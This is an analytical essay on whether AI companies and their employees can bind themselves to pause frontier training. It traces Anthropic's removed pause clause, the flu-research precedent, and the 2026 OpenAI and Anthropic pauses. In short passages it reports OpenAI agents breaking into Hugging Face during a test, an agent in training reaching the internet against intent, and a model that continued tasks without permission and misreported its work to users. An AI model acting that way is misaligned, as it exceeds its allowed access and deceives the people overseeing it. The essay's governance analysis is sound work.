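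Fear of retaliation can keep staff from acting together. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that some safety demands would qualify, such as demands about safety staffing or about AI that replaces researchers. Employees lose that protection if they strike over a public danger unrelated to their working conditions. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of leaking, according to Astral Codex Ten, which considers the accusation probably false. Even if it was true, the dismissals probably discourage other staff from putting their names on a list.

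Researchers from abroad risk their right to stay in the country as well as their salaries. Someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her. If she pledged to stop work for six months and the company dismissed her in the first week, she might have to leave before the pause ended. Researchers in China could face consequences from both their employer and their government.

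The organisers would also have to check that each signatory works where she claims to, without revealing her name to her employer. They could confirm this by emailing her work address, but the company may be able to read the message. If one of C's 40 signatories left the company before the pledge took effect, C would fall below its threshold. Once the pause began, it would be difficult to tell whether a researcher who said she was doing only safety work was also helping to improve the next model.

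The pledge closely resembles a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Unlike a company's policy, it would therefore bind the researchers who sign it even if the board or the chief executive tried to release them.

### The scientists who paused their own flu research

Scientists have made and kept a similar promise. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and cause a pandemic. In January 2012 the two men and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause this work for 60 days.

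The signatories said they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with those that already spread among ferrets, but would continue to study viruses found in nature. The pause lasted about a year. In January 2013, 40 scientists announced its end in a second letter, but added that researchers should not resume the work in countries that had not yet decided on the conditions for it. These countries included the United States, and the restriction also covered research it funded abroad.

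The flu researchers had several advantages over an AI company's staff. Many of them ran the laboratories where the experiments took place, so they could stop the work themselves. A few dozen people made up most of the field, and they knew one another's work. They had no investors waiting for a product. The pause also delayed less work than it seemed to, because both teams had finished their main experiments and were waiting to publish them. And since many of the researchers depended on government grants, they had reason to fear that officials would impose stricter rules if the researchers did nothing.

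Most of the junior scientists in these laboratories did not sign. They stopped because the heads of their laboratories had stopped, much as an engineer at an AI company would stop if the chief executive cancelled a training run. The AI executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had similar authority over their companies, but in signing it they asked the government for help.

### Whether a pause needs the staff's support

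If a company can make promises at all, it can promise a pause that most of its engineers think is foolish. Their disagreement doesn't cancel whatever the company owes the public.

An engineer's own opinion also does little to settle what she owes. She may strongly want a pause without having promised anyone that she will stop. Even if she thinks the threshold is absurd, she may be bound by an agreement she made when she joined, or by the duty that Collins thinks every member has. To commit herself, she has to act, for example by signing a conditional pledge or personally assuring outsiders that the company will pause, as some Anthropic employees did about its earlier policy.

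Whether a pause holds depends much more on the staff, although most of them do not have to believe in it. A pause ordered by the chief executive can survive many complaints as long as staff leave the machines off and do not move to a rival in large numbers. OpenAI's board lost its dispute with Sam Altman in 2023 because nearly all of the staff sided with him. A six-week pause is unlikely to provoke a similar revolt, but a two-year one might, especially if a competitor were still training models and hiring.

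If the chief executive wants to break the commitment, the pause needs active support from at least some of the staff. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to employees' objections partly because they fear losing people they need. A dozen researchers with rare skills might therefore be able to hold a chief executive to the policy where a hundred easily replaceable employees could not. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an organised group of staff could make a company's promises more believable by threatening to investigate and protest if it broke them. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, formed in 2026, aims to help workers do this. Such a group would be most useful if its members agreed before a crisis on what would count as a breach, since the chief executive will probably say that the safeguards are good enough.

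## Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic removed its pause clause before any model had triggered it, so its staff never had to enforce it. People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by removing the clause. The answer depends on the policy's wording, which changed several times, and on what employees had told outsiders about it.

### The 2023 wording

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

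Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The company designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the level that worried it. Suppose that danger begins at 600 units and the warning comes at 100. A model that gives no warning at 99 units would be tested again at 396, before it became dangerous. If the warning came and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could continue if the test had been too cautious, but only after amending the policy. Otherwise it would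 wait until it had defined the next safety level and could protect the weights from theft.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It called the ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints", but a constraint can be binding in this sense just by limiting what a company does, even if the company has no obligation to anyone to follow it.

The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help to prevent. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out moving a model to a lower safety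 level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, since this could start a "race to the bottom".

The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which Anthropic described the clause to the British government, did not mention the board's power to amend it. It called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that the company was adopting "unilaterally".

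### How the exception widened

Version 2.0, of October 2024, still included the promise to pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. It would also "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about such pauses, which presumably meant warning the staff concerned.

Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a broader escape clause in a footnote. The clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" then, because its own models would add little to the danger. Weaker safeguards are easier to put in place, so lowering them could end or prevent a pause. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including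 its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

Under this clause the other developer could be an ordinary competitor, the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, and Anthropic did not have to consult a government first. The clause also relied on an argument close to the one the company had rejected in its 2023 footnote. Anthropic left the clause out of the list of notable changes at the end of the policy, where it described itself as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who knew the 2023 policy and read only that list would not have learned that the exception was now broader.

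Two revisions in 2025 made a pause less likely without changing the pause clause. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Under the 2023 policy, missing that deadline would have delayed training. In May, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that the few employees capable of this did not much affect the risk. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic kept the pause terms and the 2024 escape clause until February 2026.

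### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and left out the general promise to stop training when its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic said that a developer who paused alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

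Anthropic therefore relied on the board's power to amend the policy rather than on its escape clause. Amending the policy did not require the company to announce that AI systems, including its own, already posed a serious risk.

Anthropic argued that it could not meet some of the old requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

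The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to protect it at least as well as ASL-3 requires, across a wider range of uses. It recommends that every developer show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal such a model, which would probably take much stronger security. Anthropic hopes to follow its recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

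Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model lacked the safeguards it needed. Now it has to describe the missing safeguards in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", such as keeping central records of all its important development work.

### When Anthropic must still delay

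An appendix to the new policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Two of them require it to delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
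| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic has one careful rival and one careless one, and all three have equally capable models. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and its competitors have not all contained the risk. A promise to pause would also require the greatest sacrifice in this situation. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. That is close, but it leaves out the case in which Anthropic has a clear lead. Even with a clear lead, the duty to delay ends once rivals catch up. If Anthropic were four months ahead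 and its rivals kept working, it might have to wait no more than four months.

The policy also leaves the company free to pause in other situations. Version 3.1 made this explicit in April 2026, though Anthropic said it had been true all along. According to the current text, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept that promise, so the wording gives an employee very little to hold her managers to.

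The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In February it covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, the test would not be met if human-led progress fell to a third of its old rate and AI tools tripled it, because the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without speeding up, whereas it wants the threshold to mark when AI begins to improve itself dramatically faster. No version after 3.4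 seems to have appeared.

### Karnofsky's case for removing it

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published on the same day as the new policy, he takes "significant responsibility" for the change and says he had pushed for it for about a year.

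He argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good, because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity and the public might not be alarmed, given how ambiguous the biology tests were. Nine months after introducing its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks pausing in that position would make it look "deluded and over-alarmist".

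His second argument is that the policy put pressure on the people who had to apply it. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Readers generally took the policy to require protection from state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

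This is a serious problem for any pause clause, since the people who judge whether a model is dangerous usually work for the company that would have to stop. Anthropic removed the clause, but it could instead have kept it and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky might reply that an outsider would still have had to enforce a requirement that nobody could meet.

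He also says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that he never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. He hoped that the policy would make staff work harder on safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing, and that governments would later turn the best practices into law. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and he says that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

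Karnofsky's second argument implies that the clause was at least practically binding, even before it had stopped a single training run. If leaders had felt free to ignore it, they would have had little reason to fear declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also treated less important parts of the policy as requirements. In 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

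### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, answered Karnofsky in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that the policy always allowed for revision, but says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it was a binding commitment. They contrasted it with an earlier, vaguer understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, and said he should hold the company to the policy's thresholds. He concludes that replacing firm conditions with goals was "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

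Habryka also thought at the time that Anthropic could not keep the promise. He repeatedly told people that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He says employees generally dismissed this and told him the company was on track.

Habryka's evidence is mostly his own memory of conversations with people he does not name, and he was already in dispute with Anthropic when many of those conversations took place. Some of it is easier to check, such as an online discussion in 2023 in which someone complained that the policy did not show when Anthropic would commit to pausing. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, replied that it did, and his colleague Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement with the reply. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic had created the impression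 of being bound also supports Habryka's account.

In 2026, Hubinger defended his reply to the claim that the policy did not make the conditions for a pause clear. He said the conditions were "very clear, right in the text". He had not discussed whether Anthropic might later change the text, which was a separate question. He also said that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

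Habryka responded with a hypothetical comparison in which a LessWrong user worries that the site might share his private messages, and Habryka tells him that the privacy policy commits the site never to do so. A week later, the site changes the policy and sends the messages to strangers. The user would not be satisfied to hear that Habryka had only been describing the policy at the time.

The comparison shows why Hubinger's defence is incomplete. Someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and an accurate description of a document can mislead him if he doesn't realise that the company may rewrite it. But the same public document permitted revisions, and Anthropic kept the clause for 29 months rather than a week. In the example, LessWrong also harms the user by sending his messages. Anthropic would have done the equivalent if it had trained a model that the old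 clause prohibited, but it says it had not yet done so when it removed the clause.

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, hold a position between these two. They state plainly that the first policy committed Anthropic to pause, whereas Karnofsky prefers to speak of "implied" commitments. They also credit the clause with raising the reputational stakes. Someone could accept both of their points and still think Anthropic was entitled to change the policy.

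### Whether an employee's assurance can bind anyone

An engineer who tells a friend that her company will pause has no authority to commit the company. On French's theory, her remark is not an act of the company, because she did not make it through the company's decision-making procedures. If such remarks counted as the company's acts, any employee could commit her employer to almost anything.

A company can still become responsible when people rely on what its staff say, if its leaders know that employees are giving outsiders the same assurance, benefit from the trust this creates and never correct it. Anthropic probably did benefit, since a reputation for unusually firm commitments helps a company recruit people who worry about AI. Habryka does not show that Anthropic's leaders knew what employees were telling him. But Hubinger made his remarks in public, and Anthropic's own description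 to the British government was not much more cautious.

What the employee herself owes depends on what she meant. Suppose a researcher at another organisation asks whether Anthropic will really stop, and she gives one of these answers:

- "The policy commits us to stop." This is a report, which was true in 2023. She owes the researcher an accurate account, including the fact that the board can amend the policy if he seems not to know it.
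- "We will stop." This is a prediction about other people's decisions. She should have good grounds for it, but if it turns out to be wrong, she has made a mistake rather than broken a promise.
- "If we don't stop, I will resign." This is a promise about her own conduct. The board cannot release her from it, because she did not make it to the board.

Most of the assurances that Habryka describes seem to have been reports or predictions, so it would be too harsh to say that the employees broke their word when the board changed the policy. Few of them could have prevented the change. An employee who invited an outsider to hold the company accountable did a little more than report or predict. She cannot give him authority over Anthropic, but she can hardly resent it if he later asks what she did to oppose the change.

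She may also owe him a correction. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before Anthropic announced it. An employee who knew this and kept telling people that the company had bound itself would have been misleading them, even though the old clause was still in force. An employee who said the same thing without knowing would only have been mistaken. Confidentiality might have prevented the first employee from revealing the plan, but it did not require her to keep giving the assurance.

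### Who relied on the clause, and who could cancel it

Habryka gives an example of how people outside Anthropic may have relied on the clause. He often argued with people who thought the United States had to build powerful AI before China did. When he objected that China would steal the models, they replied that he was wrong because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known the commitment was unrealistic. He also believes that hopes for if-then commitments drew many people into testing models when they could have campaigned for an immediate slowdown.

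Habryka's own claim is weaker in one respect, because he expected Anthropic to change the requirements and so cannot have relied on them much. A promise can still be broken even if the person who received it never believed it, but Habryka has less to complain about than someone who turned down a better-paid job because of the clause.

The board could cancel any obligation Anthropic owed only to itself. Anthropic may also have owed the pause to employees who joined because of it, but nobody appears to have asked them to vote. Karnofsky does mention a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the new goals would be as effective. A government might have consented on the public's behalf, but Anthropic does not seem to have asked one.

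The simplest answer is that nobody had to consent, because Anthropic had from the start reserved the right to amend the policy. Gilbert's walkers on Fifth Avenue had a similar understanding, so neither could complain when the other stopped. But the 2023 text gives some reason to think this right had limits. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, and it allowed for a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. If the board could abolish the pause whenever it thought this wise, the company would seem to have had little reason to describe an emergency so carefully. However, Anthropic wrote only that it "could envisage" such a step, and it did not rule out the board loosening the policy in other circumstances. By 2026 the emergency exception had also been gone for more than a year.

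### Three verdicts

The claim that the clause was never binding is much easier to defend legally than morally. A published policy is not normally a contract, and Anthropic keeps a separate framework to comply with California's statute. The clause was never morally binding only if readers had good reason to understand "we commit to pause" as a statement of what Anthropic intended for the time being. The permission to amend the policy supports that reading. But Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, promised to keep enough money to carry it out, and presented it to a government as unilateral. Companies that only want to announce their current plans have plainer ways to do it.

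A second verdict is that the clause was binding and Anthropic broke it. This is true only if Anthropic had made a promise about the clause's future, as well as about its conduct while the clause was in force, and nobody with the power to release the company had done so. The breach would be unusual because no model had triggered the clause. It would be like a man promising to drive a friend to the airport on Friday, then saying on Monday that he may not. The friend has time to book a taxi but can still complain, particularly if he turned down another lift.

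The third possibility is that the clause was binding and Anthropic properly revised it. Training past a threshold in 2025 without the required safeguards would then have been a breach, but the board was free to change the rule for later models. For the revision to be proper, the board had to follow its own procedure, and nothing suggests that it did not. It also needed the kind of reason that the right to amend was meant to cover. Karnofsky says that he had learned from design flaws, such as the pressure on those who assessed the models, and this seems to qualify. The argument that rivals would not pause is less convincing as a lesson of experience, because in 2023 Anthropic had already considered the danger from other companies' models and refused to treat it as an excuse. People who relied on the clause should also have had fair warning. Anthropic privately showed drafts to some outsiders,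 but it published the new policy on the day it took effect.

Someone who read the policy in 2023, including the paragraph on amendments, has little ground to say that Anthropic deceived him, although he could fairly have expected more notice. He has a better complaint if he asked whether the company might simply change the rule and its employees dismissed his doubts. In that case, the second verdict is at least partly right, provided Anthropic was responsible for what its employees told him.

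None of this settles what an Anthropic engineer should have done if a model had crossed one of the old thresholds the day after the change. Her managers could truthfully have said that the policy no longer required a pause, so she would have had no breach to report. If she had once assured a friend that the company would stop, she would have owed him an explanation. She would have had to decide whether to keep the machines running based on how dangerous the model was.

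## When companies did stop training in 2026

Anthropic's pause clause never caused a stop, but companies did stop work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a planned release, while Anthropic held back one model for months and postponed training another. Most of the details come from the companies, which also decided when to resume work.

Neither company has said who gave the orders. Under the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes all final decisions. He can decide without waiting for the safety advisory group, but the board can reverse him.

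### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In early August, the company's evaluations suggested that Astra, which it had not yet released, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed down because of both developments. Several restrictions overlapped:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume.
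- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- From 7 August, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as it explained in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- Until 28 August, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI lifted these restrictions as it put new safeguards in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

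### Whether OpenAI's framework required them

If a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI's framework calls for the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. In May, OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework was still in force that summer.

*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the finding about Astra, but the dates do not fit. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 18 August it was describing the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, before that finding. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. Astra had no part in that attack,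 and OpenAI had rated its earlier models "High", a level that calls for stronger security but not a halt. Executives therefore seem to have made a new decision to pause, rather than applying an existing commitment.

The restrictions on Astra more plausibly came from the framework, and Axios reported that the framework required them. But OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, not all development of Astra. A strict reader could call this a breach. OpenAI could answer that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached", and that the duty to halt ends once the company has specified the standards it needs, which it began doing at once.

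The second answer shows how much discretion the clause gives the company. OpenAI must also judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough during development, but the chief executive has the final say on that too. The company formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the post that also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI never publicly held at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate.

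The framework also has an escape clause. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays safer than the other developer. OpenAI has not announced any use of this clause for Astra.

The framework gave OpenAI's staff a threshold to test for and the company's leaders a reason to act on an uncertain result, but it did not determine how much work they stopped.

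### The 11-day stop in September

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI meant it to work offline. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further.

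EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Some work may have stopped for less than 11 days, because OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on the wider pause after stopping the affected run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the company will never resume training the model involved.

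In August, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing an activity. In September, they took about five times as long to stop the run. The rule covered only likely breaches of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI may not have classed this alert as one. But the delay illustrates how people can fail to stop work because they are slow or unsure, even when stopping it is their job and nobody wants it to continue.

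The framework arguably supports this stop better than it supports the two-week pause in the summer. It requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, and OpenAI had just admitted that its controls had a gap. If any of the paused models were Critical, continuing to train them would have been hard to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI instead explained that its safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not get online.

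### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of Astra, in October. It dropped the plan in late September because the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or gave users a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

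It is unclear whether the framework set that bar. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that misreports its work could contribute to such harm, but Jain described more ordinary failures. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

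This decision did not require anyone to stop training models. OpenAI hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model for later versions, and by 18 November EconoTimes was reporting the risk ratings of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was also to a release. It held back Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

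On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards of security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) that it wanted to meet before training. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

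Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of some newer models, and that for 14 days after training a frontier model it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for less than a quarter of the time it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

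Anthropic's leaders chose to delay training, and no written commitment seems to have required them to. The company had removed its pause clause in February. Its current policy allows a delay but requires one in only two situations. Neither seems to have applied, since Amodei describes the leading American companies as close together and nobody claims that they have all contained the risk.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the new date. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn, including new versions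 of Fable and Mythos ten days before it went public. The delay may reduce Anthropic's future revenue but did not interrupt current sales.

### How the orders reached staff

An AI company can stop a training run without persuading many people, because it controls the computers. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model within seconds. If the company used such a system on the engineer's run, her opinion of the pause would hardly matter. But the system would be little help to her if the chief executive wanted to continue, since he would decide whether anyone used it.

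Anthropic relied partly on reassigning staff. According to Mathur, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and the teams that run finished models. It is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its summer pauses.

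Reassigning staff makes a pause easier to sustain. Employees with useful work have less reason to leave for a competitor, and the company would have to move them back before it could resume at full speed. But an employee who accepts a transfer is following an ordinary instruction. She would probably have accepted it even if she thought the delay was pointless, so her compliance does not show that she felt bound by any commitment to pause.

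Anthropic's 14-day rule depends more on individual researchers. The rule still lets them use a new model for work on alignment, security and safety, which can be hard to separate from work on capabilities. For example, a better way of detecting a model's mistakes might also help train a more capable one. Anthropic decides which work is allowed, as Tech Trenches complains, but a researcher who wants to follow the rule will often have to judge for herself whether an experiment qualifies.

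### When a chief executive's words commit the company

On 12 September, leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei published an essay that morning and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work.

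A chief executive can commit his company to things he has the authority to arrange, but most of what these four wrote was opinion about what the industry should do. One way to tell a commitment from an opinion is to ask whether anyone could later show that the company had failed to do what he said.

By that test, Amodei (2026) made one clear commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to let independent evaluators work inside the company. If it had let nobody in, it would have broken its word. He also wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, but he gave no rate, date or new instructions for engineers, and "we" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry.

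The essay's significance depends on whether Amodei was speaking for Anthropic about something he could make it do. He published it on his personal website, but that matters little because he also announced the training delay there, and the delay was plainly Anthropic's decision.

Altman's position is harder to check. The Los Angeles Times quotes him saying that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but outsiders do not know how fast OpenAI could otherwise have gone. A company could speed up and still meet this standard. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic could still say that it would have gone faster without its safety work. Outsiders could, however, verify Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, which he said was because the company had too much safety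 work to do.

Musk had the authority to slow his own company but did not say that he would. Hassabis would have needed Alphabet's chief executive to agree before he could commit the company to anything costly. On Gilbert's theory, the four might at most have a joint commitment to a view, as Roz and Mark do. If they do, Altman could rebuke Musk for denying that AI development should slow down, but not for training another model.

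Their statements may still have been binding in practice, because public challenges make it more embarrassing for a company to do nothing. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know they had only been trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence an election.

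In his November essay, Amodei came closer to a general promise to pause. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition has no threshold and no test, and he did not say whose belief would count. He put it in parentheses, in a sentence where he called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". An employee could cite the promise, but Amodei would not break it by continuing development as long as he still believed AI could be built safely.

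### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On the day Amodei's November essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

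Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because that can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

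OpenAI has made a proposal and Anthropic has questioned its central measure, perplexity, so neither yet owes the other a pause. If they reached an agreement, each could demand that the other comply, and on Gilbert's theory neither chief executive could cancel it alone. The dispute over perplexity matters because neither company could hold the other to a limit without a reliable way to tell when a model had passed it.

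### Short stops that leaders chose

The 2026 cases are good evidence that an AI company can make its members stop work for days or weeks. Nothing resembled the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023. Neither company has reported that employees refused to comply or left because of a pause, though a company might not publicise such refusals or departures.

However, the leaders of both companies wanted these stops and could end them once they were satisfied. The cases therefore show that staff will generally obey leaders who want to pause, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a commitment can restrain leaders who want to continue. OpenAI's framework came closest to being tested in this way in August, but the company prepared its safeguards within weeks and never had to choose between a long halt and a clear breach.

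The companies also lost fairly little by stopping. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, although funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day regardless of the news. A two-year pause would be very different, especially if the company's executives came to think that the original threshold had been a mistake. The public record may also make companies look more cautious than they are, since a company has much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it considered one and carried on.

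Anthropic may face a somewhat harder test in January. If its safety work is behind schedule, its leaders will have to extend a delay they have already called costly, while their competitors continue training. The same leaders will decide whether the work is behind schedule.
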